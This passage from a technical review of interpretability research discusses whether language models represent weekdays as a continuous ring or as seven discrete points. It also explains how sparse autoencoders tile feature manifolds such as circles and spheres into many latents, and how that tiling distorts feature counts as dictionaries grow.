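Gupta and colleagues argue that a ring is continuous only if inputs naturally produce activations between the days and those activations affect the model's behaviour as intermediate values would. Their first experiment measures sensitivity, or how much later activations respond to a small change in an earlier one.

This approach builds on *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024), which found regions of activation space where small changes hardly affect the output, separated by boundaries where the output changes rapidly. Similar prompts tend to fall in the same region. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) notes that this robustness depends on the direction of the change and grows with the distance between the change and the measurement. If the days are separate states,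 sensitivity to small changes should be low at each day and higher in between.

Gupta and colleagues used 20 sentences, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", each with all seven days. In layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted a closed spline through the average activations for the seven days. To steer a sentence about day $s$ to position $u$ on the ring, they replaced the activation $a$ at the weekday token with

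$$x = a + \sigma(u) - c_s,$$

where $\sigma(u)$ is the point on the spline and $c_s$ is the average for day $s$. This changes the day and leaves the rest of the activation alone.

With equal steps around the ring, the output at the end of the sentence barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, so the response looked like a staircase. This contrast grew from layer to layer. Steering at layer 28 instead produced a much smoother response.

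They then computed the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the layer 28 activation with respect to the layer 2 activation. Its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) measures the combined response to small changes in all directions. They evaluated the norm over a grid of points covering the ring's interior and surroundings and found seven minima, one at each day. The regions of low sensitivity also extended outwards from the ring like spokes.

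The next table gives the sensitivity between the days divided by the sensitivity at the days, for points on the ring in three models:

| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, outside the ring's subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

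The large ratios along the ring don't rule out a continuous angle at layer 2. Later layers might round that angle to the nearest day, which would also explain why the steps sharpen with depth. The other directions are probably a better test of whether the activations between days are unnatural, because there is no obvious reason why rounding an angle would affect them. The pattern in those directions is clear in Mistral, modest in Llama and absent in GPT-2 XL.

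### Why the two steering experiments disagree

Gupta and colleagues steered a different token than Wurgaft and colleagues did, in a much earlier layer and with different prompts. To test whether the prompts caused the disagreement, they repeated the experiment on the weekday arithmetic questions. Steering the weekday token at layer 2 again produced steps, while steering the final token at layer 28 produced a smooth change.

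They attribute the smooth change at layer 28 to the layer's closeness to the output, where a change in the activation translates fairly directly into a change in the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Moving from Monday's activation to Tuesday's gradually lowers one score and raises the other, so the probabilities also change gradually. This would happen even if the model never produced the activation halfway between the two, so the smooth change is compatible with seven separate states.

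Steering the final token in an early layer wouldn't settle the matter, because that token doesn't contain the answer yet. At layer 2, Gupta and colleagues could recover the correct day from it only 12% of the time, which is below chance. They could recover the day named in the question from that day's own token every time.

Another possible explanation for the steps is that the model has seven separate words for the days, and steering changes their logits a lot. When Gupta and colleagues excluded the weekday words from the output, the effect shrank substantially, but its seven peaks remained. The words whose logits followed the sevenfold pattern most closely weren't weekday names, and their output directions were no more similar to those of weekday names than the output directions of random words were.

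### Does the ring encode the time of day?

Gupta and colleagues tested the interpretation that Engels and colleagues suggested. They gave Llama sentences that combined each day with 22 clock times, and read the activation at the weekday token. The first principal component tracked the time, and the next two contained the weekday ring. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation among the average activations for different times lay outside the weekday plane.

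The remaining 0.2% shifted activations around the ring in the expected direction, with early times closer to the previous day and late times closer to the next. But the largest shift was 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. If the ring encoded time evenly, with noon at each day's average position, a time just before midnight would shift the activation by 22° to 30°. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", shifted activations about as much as the time phrases did, so the small shifts may not reflect time.

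They next tested whether the model uses these shifts by giving it prompts that end just before a time, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". They computed the model's predicted hour by averaging over 625 ways of writing a time. They then steered the weekday token up to halfway towards a neighbouring day, a point that would represent midnight if the ring encoded time. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours (1.2 minutes).

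The comparison direction was the difference between the model's activations for "late" and "early" phrases, with the part along the ring removed. Steering by the same distance in this direction moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Steering in a random direction had almost no effect. The model therefore represents the time of day at the weekday token in a direction outside the ring, so time adds to the local dimension separately from the weekday.

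This is strong evidence against a continuous clock on Llama's ring. However, Engels and colleagues found their shifts in Mistral, which Gupta and colleagues used only for the sensitivity measurements. Gupta and colleagues' results on time, uncertainty and natural text are for Llama alone.

### Does it encode uncertainty between days?

A point between Monday and Tuesday could also mean that the model is unsure which day is correct. The smooth shift in probability that Wurgaft and colleagues reported would fit this reading. Gupta and colleagues tested it with 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". The wording ranged from complete confidence in one day to complete confidence in the other, and the two days were one, two or three days apart. Gupta and colleagues read the layer 28 activation at the final full stop.

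When the wording was uncertain between two days, the activation stayed close to one day's spoke and moved inwards, rather than lying halfway between the two as an even blend would. With evenly balanced wording, the mean radius was 21% to 27% smaller than with fully confident wording. For days two apart, it fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the typical angle from the nearest spoke stayed at about a fifth of the angle between neighbouring days' spokes. Once the wording favoured the other of the two days, 76% to 95% of activations lay nearest to that day's spoke.

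The average over all balanced prompts can still fall between the days, because some activations lie near one day and some near the other. Gupta and colleagues therefore averaged each cluster separately. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern. For adjacent days, however, the spokes were too close for the clusters to separate cleanly.

This result favours seven points of varying magnitude. These add 1 to the local dimension if the magnitude varies continuously, and 0 if it takes only a few fixed values. Five levels of wording can't show that it varies continuously.

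### What natural text does to the ring

The remaining possibility is that some other, untested property fills the arcs. Gupta and colleagues looked for one in 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Each was 16 tokens long and ended in a weekday. They used a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the ring, then examined the layer 28 activations from the rest in that plane.

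The weekday activations form seven distinct clusters once the shift shared by all seven days is removed. Before that, the arcs between days looked full, because activations for the same day had a typical scatter of 0.65 ring radii, not much less than the 0.90 radii between neighbouring days. To find the cause of the scatter, the researchers replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six days, which gave seven versions with the same preceding text, and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. This removed any shift that the text caused in all seven days equally, and the scatter fell to 0.23 radii. The text mostly moves the whole ring, sometimes changing its size, but hardly rotates it.

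Variation in the weekday plane therefore isn't necessarily variation in the weekday feature. The raw activations for Monday spread in both directions of the plane, as they would on a continuous ring of varying magnitude, but much of that spread comes from the rest of the sentence. Even after the subtraction, the remaining scatter of 0.23 radii is about 0.16 in each direction if it is evenly spread, which is about three times the noise level at which local PCA, with a 5% threshold, could still identify a continuous ring as one-dimensional. Local PCA therefore couldn't reliably distinguish the rows of the first table on these activations.

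The natural-text test may also miss intermediate times because of English word order. In "Monday night", the time comes after the day, and an activation at "Monday" can't depend on later words. Later tokens could in principle hold the combined meaning, but Gupta and colleagues found that the ring shrinks to about a tenth of its size at those tokens and the day is mostly hard to recover.

### How far the evidence goes

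Gupta and colleagues are cautious about the sensitivity results because researchers don't yet know what causes regions of low sensitivity, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations. The arcs are also part of a fitted spline, so high sensitivity along them wouldn't rule out the model having real intermediate activations elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues see this as a problem for any study that interprets such fitted curves.

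The results on time, uncertainty and natural text are stronger evidence because their inputs could have produced points between the weekdays on the circle. For Llama, seven separate points of varying magnitude seem the best description. On that description, the weekday adds 1 to the local dimension, because only the magnitude varies continuously.

Gupta and colleagues stress that these results don't make the circle spurious. The seven points can still be values of one property rather than separate features, arranged in an order that reflects how the days occur in text. But the results remove Olah's continuity argument for a single feature, because in Llama the time of day mostly doesn't move the activation between days.

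### Colour, temperature and other continuous quantities

Weekdays may be an unusually poor test of continuity. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a concept with only seven values is especially likely to look discrete, and they leave continuously varying concepts such as colour to future work. Other researchers have used steering to test some of these concepts.

Bhalla and colleagues studied temperature and colour in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. For temperature, they put different numbers into the sentence "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside". For colour, they used about 900 hex colour codes. They grouped the activations into five to ten ranges of temperature or hue, averaged each group, and moved the activation in small steps between neighbouring averages. The model's probabilities for words such as "chilly", "warm" and "hot" for temperature, or "yellow" and "green" for colour, changed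 smoothly.

This is better evidence for continuity than the late-layer weekday result, because 13 layers remain after the intervention and, unlike with weekdays, real inputs exist between the averages, such as 71 degrees between 70 and 72. However, the experiment followed only a few words for each concept, so it doesn't show whether the model can distinguish two shades of green. Bhalla and colleagues describe "manifold" as a working assumption about such structures.

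Colour may be continuous but uneven. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that hues form a continuous closed curve in models that process both images and text. The hues called "green" lie close together on it, so the spacing partly follows colour names. Uneven spacing doesn't change how much a continuous curve adds to the local dimension, but if the greens merged into a single point, hue would add nothing there.

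Colour words alone provide less evidence. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) compares distances between activations for colour descriptions with distances in CIE-LAB, a colour space designed to match perceived differences. It covers five text-only models and one that also processes images. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, agreement ranged from 0 to 0.2, and was usually highest in early to middle layers before falling towards the output. A model could still have a continuous colour feature that arranges colours differently from human perception. The study didn't include steering between colours.

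Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) give a more controlled example in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one roughly matched the distribution. With the spread held at 100, activations for means from 300 to 700 formed a smooth curve. Without further training, they could estimate the direction that identified a mean of 350 from the directions for 300 and 400, which suggests that the representation varies smoothly between them.

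When Sarfati and colleagues steered along the curve, the predicted mean moved and the spread stayed mostly the same. When they steered in a straight line, the predictions were far too spread out by the time their mean reached 500. But they steered in the last layer, so the objection to the smooth weekday result at layer 28 also applies here. The better evidence for continuity is that any intermediate mean can occur as a real input.

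Wurgaft and colleagues also studied physical position, using a small network trained to predict video frames of a car driving out of a valley. Steering along a curve fitted to the network's activations moved the car smoothly through the intermediate positions, while steering in a straight line produced blurred frames and then a sudden jump. The result meets both of Gupta and colleagues' conditions fairly directly, because the car passes through those positions in the training videos and the steered frames show it there. It doesn't establish that language models represent colour or temperature in the same way.

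In practice, whether a feature looks continuous depends mainly on how the gap between its values compares with the scatter around each value. Llama's neighboring weekdays are 0.90 radii apart with a scatter of 0.23 after the shared shift is removed, so the gaps remain visible. Haiku's character count also takes only whole values, but the typical reading error is 5 characters, so neighboring values overlap and the count would appear continuous in a measurement of local dimension.

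## How do sparse autoencoders split a manifold into many latents?

Each SAE latent has a single direction, so an SAE needs several latents to represent a circle or a curve. The number it uses depends partly on how many can be active at once.

An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes a strength $z_j$ for each latent $j$ and replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation $x$ by adding up the latents' directions $d_j$, each of length 1, in proportion to these strengths. In the standard design, which Bricken and colleagues used, training minimises the average of

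$$\Big\| x - \sum_j z_j d_j \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j .$$

The formula leaves out a constant offset. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength, and a larger $\lambda$ generally leaves fewer latents active. Some later designs replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active latents.

### Covering a circle

Because strengths can't be negative, two latents can reconstruct only the points between their directions on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Three latents with directions 120° apart can reconstruct the whole circle exactly if two can be active at once, since every point lies between two of the three directions.

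If only one latent can be active at a time, the reconstruction must lie on that latent's ray, so most points on the unit circle are reconstructed with a small error. With $n$ evenly spaced directions, the points farthest from any direction are at an angle of $\pi/n$ from the nearest one and have an error of $\sin(\pi/n)$. Keeping the error to at most 0.1 therefore requires at least 32 latents.

Extra directions reduce the penalty even when two latents can be active at once. Reconstructing a point halfway between two of the three directions requires both latents at strength 1, for a total of 2, while a latent pointing at it would need a strength of only 1. With $n$ evenly spaced directions and exact reconstruction, the total strength averages $\tan(\pi/n)/(\pi/n)$ over the circle.

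| Evenly spaced directions | Worst error with one active latent | Average total strength with two active latents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 1.65 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 12 | 0.26 | 1.02 |
| 32 | 0.10 | 1.003 |

With twelve directions, the total strength is already close to its minimum of 1, so adding more reduces the penalty only slightly. The error with one active latent falls much more slowly as directions are added, so a tight limit on active latents is a stronger reason for fine splitting.

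All the features in an input share that limit. In the layer of 10,000 features with 1,000 circles, the average input activates 18 rays and 2 circles. If the SAE can use only 20 latents per input, giving each circle two latents would leave out two rays. Leaving out a ray of strength 1 adds 1 to the squared error, but approximating a point on a circle with one of 32 latents adds only about 0.003 on average. Splitting the circles therefore produces much less error, as long as the dictionary has room for 32 latents per circle.

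A varying radius doesn't require more latents, because each latent can scale its direction up or down. A circle that consists of only seven separate points, as the weekdays seem to in Llama, needs at most seven latents. With one latent per day, the SAE can reconstruct every weekday exactly, so splitting further doesn't improve the reconstruction.

### Spheres and larger subspaces

The number of latents rises steeply with dimension. To keep the error below 0.1 with one active latent, a circle needs 32 latents, an ordinary sphere at least 399, and a sphere in four-dimensional space about 4,700. These figures come from dividing the area of the sphere by the area that one latent covers.

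Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general lower bound. They consider a feature that occupies a subspace of $d$ dimensions, with values at a distance $t$ from the origin. The decoder has $N$ directions and can use at most $k$ of them for any one input, where $k$ is less than $d$. To rebuild every value with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, it needs

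$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}.$$

The constant $C$ depends on $d$, $k$ and how much of the sphere of radius $t$ the feature's values fill. The values must fill at least a small patch of the sphere, and $\varepsilon$ must be small compared with that patch.

The proof compares areas. Any $k$ directions span a subspace, and the values within $\varepsilon$ of it form a thin band on the sphere. The band's area is at most a constant times $(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$. There are at most $kN^k$ ways to choose the directions, and their bands together must cover the patch. So $N^k$ must be at least some constant times $(t/\varepsilon)^{d-k}$, and taking the $k$-th root gives the bound.

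The number of directions needed falls quickly as more latents can be active. If $d = 6$, the error is a tenth of $t$ and we ignore the constants, the bound is 100,000 for one active latent, 100 for two and 10 for three. Once $k$ reaches $d$, the feature needs only $d$ perpendicular directions. For a circle with one active latent, the bound grows as $1/\varepsilon$, as in the exact calculation. But the bound allows negative strengths, so each direction covers two opposite parts of the circle, and 16 directions cover as much of it as 32 latents.

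Dalili and Mahdavi call $d$ the feature's intrinsic dimension, but it is the dimension of the subspace the feature occupies, which is 2 for a circle. The difference matters for curves that twist through many dimensions, because such curves don't fill a patch of the sphere. Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count occupies six dimensions but varies along only one coordinate. For a closed curve that combines waves of one, two and three cycles in equal parts, 68 directions along the curve would keep the error below 0.1. Covering the whole sphere in the same six dimensions would take more than 500,000. So a high embedding dimension doesn't by itself imply a huge number of latents.

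The bound also extends to inputs with several active features, but only if the features' subspaces hardly overlap. With 20 active features, any overlap between directions from different subspaces must be below 1/39, or about 0.026. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, so the layer of 10,000 features doesn't meet this condition.

### Does training lead to splitting?

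The lower bound applies when few latents can be active for one feature, but it doesn't show that training produces an SAE with so few active latents. Dalili and Mahdavi address this with a second result about the penalty. The penalty makes the best strength for each active latent slightly too low. If $d$ perpendicular latents are active, their combined error is $\sqrt{d}$ times what a single well-aligned latent would leave. A new latent that points between the existing ones can therefore reduce the loss.

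They prove that if a dictionary contains a perfect set of $d$ perpendicular directions and a spare latent, rotating the spare latent into the feature's subspace eventually lowers the loss, so the perfect set is not optimal. They conclude that the standard objective drives trained SAEs towards exponentially many latents per feature.

The theorem is narrower than that conclusion. It applies to one feature spread evenly over its sphere, with no other features competing for the spare latent, and assumes that the encoder always finds the best strengths for the latents. It doesn't cover designs that limit the number of active latents instead of penalising their strength. The loss can also stay constant over the first part of the rotation, so training might never begin the rotation. The estimate of how many latents the feature ends up with relies on a less formal argument.

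Their simulations do show splitting in both kinds of design. They fitted dictionaries of 256 latents to a circle, a sphere and a helix in 64 dimensions, using five standard SAE designs. The SAEs spread these shapes over tens to hundreds of latents with similar directions. However, the data contained so few shapes that many latents were available for each one.

### Compact capture, shattering and dilution

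Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In compact capture, a small fixed group of latents rebuilds every point on it. They require this group to be no larger than the manifold's embedding dimension, so a circle would have two latents, whose strengths act as coordinates. (The circle in the earlier calculation needs three because its latents can't have negative strengths and there is no offset to shift it.)

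The other two, shattering and dilution, are forms of tiling. In shattering, each latent responds to its own stretch of the manifold and is mostly inactive elsewhere, so a longer curve needs more latents. In dilution, several latents are active at each point, and the active group changes gradually along the manifold. Dilution often uses about ten times as many latents in total as compact capture would need.

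All three can rebuild the activations well, so we can't tell from the reconstruction error which one an SAE has learned.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that compact capture occurs under certain conditions. Suppose a manifold lies in a flat subspace of $k$ dimensions, and $k$ of the decoder's directions span that subspace. Suppose also that the dot product of any two directions in the dictionary is at most $\delta$ in size, where

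$$\delta < \frac{1}{2k-1}.$$

If the SAE reconstructs the manifold well, an idealised decoder can rebuild it from those $k$ latents alone, with an error of the same order as the SAE's. The limit on $\delta$ is 1/3 for a flat circle and 1/11 for a curve that occupies six dimensions.

These conditions exclude tiling. Among 32 evenly spaced directions on a circle, neighbours have a dot product of 0.98, and three directions 120° apart still have dot products of magnitude 0.5. The theorem also assumes that the dictionary contains the right $k$ directions. Its idealised decoder selects directions one at a time, recalculates all the strengths after each choice and can make them negative. A real SAE computes its strengths in a single step. So the theorem shows that a suitable dictionary would be enough for compact capture, but not that training finds one.

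### Manifolds with known answers

To see what trained SAEs do, Bhalla and colleagues made artificial activations from 48 manifolds, six versions of each of eight types: circles, spheres, tori (doughnut shapes), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They placed each manifold in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space and scaled them all to the same average size, since otherwise an SAE could reduce its error most by concentrating on the largest ones. Each activation was the sum of one point from each of four randomly selected manifolds, plus a little noise.

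They trained SAEs with 512 latents on two million such activations, limiting the number of active latents to values between 3 and 25. To measure capture, they selected, for each manifold, the few decoder directions that best explained its true contribution to the activations. They then checked how much of that contribution the SAE rebuilt from those latents alone. If an SAE captured a manifold compactly, it would score nearly perfectly with as many latents as the manifold has embedding dimensions.

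The score was highest with about four active latents and fell when the limit on active latents was lower or higher. At low limits, the manifolds were shattered across latents shared with other manifolds. At intermediate limits, compact groups of latents formed. At high limits, the SAE used many redundant latents for each point, which is called dilution. Training rewards only lower error, so it doesn't encourage an SAE with a limit of 25 to leave latents inactive once it has enough to describe an input.

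At the peak of four, though, the latents probably don't capture the manifolds completely. Each activation contains four manifolds, so a limit of four active latents leaves an average of one per manifold, and reconstructing most points on a circle from a fixed pair of latents requires both. On average, the four manifolds together occupy 10.5 dimensions. Grouping latents by which ones were active together gave the clearest match to the manifolds at limits of about 8 to 16.

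The test data are also probably less crowded than a language model's activations. The embedding dimensions of the 48 manifolds add up to 126, just below the 128 available, so the data involve no superposition by the researchers' definition. The results show that the limit on active latents can move an SAE from one regime to another, but the best limit for a real model could be very different.

### Five SAE designs on Llama 3.1

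Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs of five designs on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens. The standard design penalises the total strength of the latents' activations. The other four (JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) differ mostly in how they choose the active latents. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents for a layer of 4,096 dimensions, and most of the SAEs had target limits of 64, 128 or 256 active latents. The researchers analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations.

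They tested these SAEs on sets of sentences that varied one concept, such as temperature, age, colour, weekday or year. For each concept, they again selected the most useful latents one at a time and measured how well the selected latents rebuilt the activations. Averaged over concepts and SAE designs, reconstruction kept improving well after the number of selected latents passed the embedding dimension, and then levelled off. With compact capture, it would have levelled off at the embedding dimension. The researchers conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds.

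The researchers knew exactly what each manifold contributed in the artificial data but not in Llama, so some of the extra latents in Llama may represent differences between sentences that have nothing to do with the concept. This is a bigger concern for formality, which they tested on 1,000 varied sentences, than for temperature, where only the number in a fixed sentence changed. An average over all concepts and designs could also hide a few cases that came close to compact capture.

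Earlier results from GPT-2 also suggest this. Dalili and Mahdavi report that the clusters Engels and colleagues found in that model contained 9 latents for days, 16 for months and 10 for years, although the main structure in each cluster appeared in about three directions.

### Latents for years and days

The latents for calendar years illustrate dilution. Bhalla and colleagues plotted the ten most relevant latents of each SAE for sentences containing different years. In most SAEs, some latents responded to the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. The responses rose and fell smoothly, and several latents covered the same years.

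A latent for years ending in 7 is active for 1957, 1967 and 1977, so it covers several separate parts of the curve. This would make sense if Llama represents years, like other numbers, partly on a circle with a period of 10, because the latent would then cover one position on that circle. Using ten latents for the last digit and twenty for the decade is also more efficient than using one per year, since those 30 latents could identify any of 200 years.

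For the days of the week, the researchers sampled points in the space spanned by the three directions along which the weekday activations vary most, and recorded which latent responded most strongly at each point. Individual latents responded selectively to particular days, as expected if Llama's weekday ring consists of seven separate points.

### Splitting a concept and splitting a curve

Researchers also use the term "feature splitting" when a broad concept divides into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In a dictionary of 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents for the same layer, they found three. One responded mostly to letters in base64 strings, another mostly to digits, and the third to strings that decode to ordinary text.

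These latents correspond to distinctions that one can check without the SAE. The researchers tested the third by decoding the strings. The other two predict mostly the same next tokens, but the latent for digits gives much lower scores to other digits. This makes sense because the model's tokeniser usually merges neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit rarely follows a single-digit token.

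A continuous curve has no such natural dividing lines. Rotating all 32 directions on a uniform circle by 5° moves every boundary between latents but leaves the errors unchanged, so the data don't favour either arrangement. The three base64 latents may therefore reflect several features that the network represents separately, but the 32 latents on a circle still represent one feature.

A single latent often isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the company behind the Llama experiments, describes one latent labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and another that responds to extreme heat. They are active at opposite ends of the same temperature curve, although they look like two narrow concepts. Both kinds of splitting can occur together. In Haiku, most character-count latents divide the curve by position, but a few differ in the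 line widths they prefer.

### Why do two SAEs divide the same curve differently?

On a uniform circle, many sets of directions work equally well, so the random starting values of training can determine which set an SAE learns. The SAE's design also affects how it divides the space. In Bhalla and colleagues' weekday plots, SAEs with a penalty on total activation strength tended to divide it along straight boundaries, while TopK SAEs tended to divide it by angle.

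They then compared different SAEs by matching the latents of one as closely as possible to those of another. The decoder directions matched poorly, and the latents' responses to random text matched only slightly better. But the responses matched well on inputs from a single manifold. They infer that different SAEs preserve the same geometry even if their individual latents differ. This could partly explain why SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different latents. However, the SAEs also differed in design, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the disagreement comes from random starting values.

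For Haiku's character count, some divisions of the curve are better than others. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes learned latents that covered very similar ranges of counts, with the ranges gradually widening at higher counts. They call this division "in some sense canonical" and suggest that the start of the line anchors it, because the count can't go below zero.

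If they are right, arbitrary divisions should be most common on closed curves, which have no ends. Even on these curves, some latent positions can fit the data better than others. An SAE trained on weekdays would do better with its latents pointing at the seven days, and one trained on colours could reduce its average error by placing more latents where common colours lie. The latents in the circle calculation can rotate freely only because all angles are equally common.

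### Are local latents a valid description?

Gurnee and colleagues regard latents and manifolds as two ways of describing the same object, so in their view splitting a curve into latents is not a mistake. The character count of a token determines its position on the curve, as well as which of the ten latents are active and how strongly. Apart from the reconstruction error, the strengths contain the same information as the position.

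The latents were also useful in practice because the researchers discovered the curve through them. They first tried to find the mechanism without latents, by training classifiers and swapping activations, but made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They learned which quantities to look for by studying the latents. Dozens of latents seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and their roles became clear only after tests on artificial text.

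The disadvantage of a description in terms of latents is that it has many pieces and many interactions between them, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". If ten latents represented the character count and another ten represented the line width, a full account of how an attention head compares the two would involve up to 100 pairs. In the geometric description, the head rotates one curve until it lines up with the other. But that description requires knowing which variable the curve represents, and working it out took the researchers a lot of time. For concepts that are harder to measure than a character count, the latents may be the only description available.

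Bhalla and colleagues agree that SAEs preserve the geometry, but they are more pessimistic about individual latents. In a diluted representation, a single latent covers only part of the manifold and may respond to other things too, so a label based on it alone can be misleading. Changing one latent can also move the activation off the manifold. Suppose the seven days of the week each have their own latent, evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and the activation is at Monday. Turning on Wednesday's latent at strength 1 without turning off Monday's moves the activation to Tuesday's angle, but at a distance of about 1.25 from the centre.

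The papers may disagree partly because they studied different examples. Haiku's ten latents form an orderly sequence and outnumber the curve's embedding dimensions by only four. The groups of latents in Llama are much larger relative to their manifolds and overlap less regularly, so the individual latents are harder to interpret.

Whether the latents are orderly matters little for counting features. A dictionary with 32 latents describes every point on a continuous circle to within 0.1, and one with 315 latents to within 0.01. Both descriptions are valid, but the number of latents reflects their accuracy, and the circle is one feature in either case.

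## Does splitting distort feature counts as autoencoders grow?

An SAE has a fixed number of latents, so if it uses one to divide a curve more finely, it can't use that latent to represent a new feature. If larger SAEs use most of their extra latents this way, a dictionary ten times the size may represent far fewer than ten times as many features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this would happen. They adapted a model from *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) that was built to explain why the error of neural networks falls so predictably as they grow.

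### Latents as a budget

Suppose an SAE with $N$ latents gives $n_i$ of them to feature $i$, which is present on a share $p_i$ of inputs. Let $L_i(n_i)$ be the average loss on that feature when it is present, including both the reconstruction error and the penalty. The SAE then has to choose the $n_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

The loss splits into separate terms like this only if each latent responds to one feature and points within that feature's subspace, and the subspaces of different features are perpendicular. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real SAEs violate these assumptions.

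If every feature is either off or on at a fixed strength, one latent represents each feature completely and a second adds nothing. The best SAE with $N$ latents gives one to each of the $N$ most common features, so the number of latents equals the number of features found.

A circle can use more latents, because each one reduces the error further. With one active latent and $n$ evenly spaced directions, the mean squared error on a circle of radius 1 is about $\pi^2/(3n^2)$, so one more latent reduces the error by about $6.6/n^3$ each time the circle is present. If we ignore the penalty, the first latent for a ray of strength 1 reduces the error by 1 each time the ray is present. If the circle is 1,000 times as common as the ray, the SAE should therefore use about 19 latents for the circle before it uses any for the ray.

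### Two regimes

The general result depends on two exponents. The first, $\alpha$, describes how fast features become rarer with rank, where the $i$-th most common feature has frequency $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. The second, $\beta$, describes how fast the loss on one feature falls with the number of latents $n$ it receives, where $L(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$. For simplicity, Michaud and colleagues give every feature the same $\beta$.

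At the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another can't reduce the loss, so the last latent on each feature must save the same amount. That amount is proportional to $p_i\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$, which gives

$$n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}.$$

Count a feature as found if it gets at least one latent, and let $D$ be the number found. The rarest of these has one latent, so $n_i = (D/i)^\gamma$, and adding up all the latents gives

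$$N = D^\gamma \sum_{i=1}^{D} i^{-\gamma}.$$

If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, then $\gamma$ is less than 1 and the sum grows roughly as $D^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$. The powers of $D$ combine to give $D \approx (1-\gamma)N$, so the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents.

If $\beta$ is less than $\alpha$, the sum approaches a constant however many terms it has. Then $N$ grows as $D^\gamma$, and

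$$D \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

The exponent is below 1, so the share of latents that represent new features keeps shrinking. Michaud and colleagues call this regime pathological. A small $\beta$ causes it because, although extra latents do little to reduce a feature's loss, the reduction from each one shrinks slowly, so a common feature can go on absorbing latents for a long time.

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the exponent is $1.2/1.5 = 0.8$, so an SAE with 100 times as many latents finds $100^{0.8} \approx 40$ times as many features. The next table shows the equation's solution for $N$ at two sizes.

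| Latents | Features found, $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 1$ | Features found, $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 260,000 | 20,000 |
| 100 million | 25 million | 760,000 |

In the last column, the most common feature takes up more than a fifth of the latents. But even in the middle column, where the number of features grows in proportion to the number of latents, there are about four latents per feature. A researcher could correct the latent count by dividing by four only if they knew both exponents.

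### One manifold is enough

The model gives every feature the same loss curve, which is unrealistic if most features are rays. Michaud and colleagues therefore ran a simulation with $\alpha = 0.5$ in which only the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed just one latent. When $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$, a simulated SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features and used the other 97 million latents on the manifold.

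The figure can be checked by comparing the savings from two latents. The last latent on the manifold saves $\beta n^{-(1+\beta)}$, in units of the manifold's frequency, and the first latent on the feature of rank $i$ saves $i^{-1.5}$. With $n = 97$ million and $\beta = 0.05$, the two savings are equal at a rank of about 2.9 million.

The simulation didn't involve training an SAE. It assumes that the loss on one manifold would follow the same power law up to nearly 100 million latents, far more than Michaud and colleagues tested.

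### SAEs trained on circles and spheres

To see how loss actually falls as SAEs grow, they trained SAEs on artificial data that contained one manifold at a time. On a circle of fixed radius, an SAE with a penalty on total activation strength used extra latents to tile the circle more finely. This lowered the loss slightly, until the loss levelled off after a few dozen latents. On higher-dimensional spheres, SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents without the loss levelling off. For spheres of dimension 6 to 8, the slope between 100 and 10,000 latents gave a $\beta$ of roughly 0.05, so the loss fell by only about a fifth over that range.

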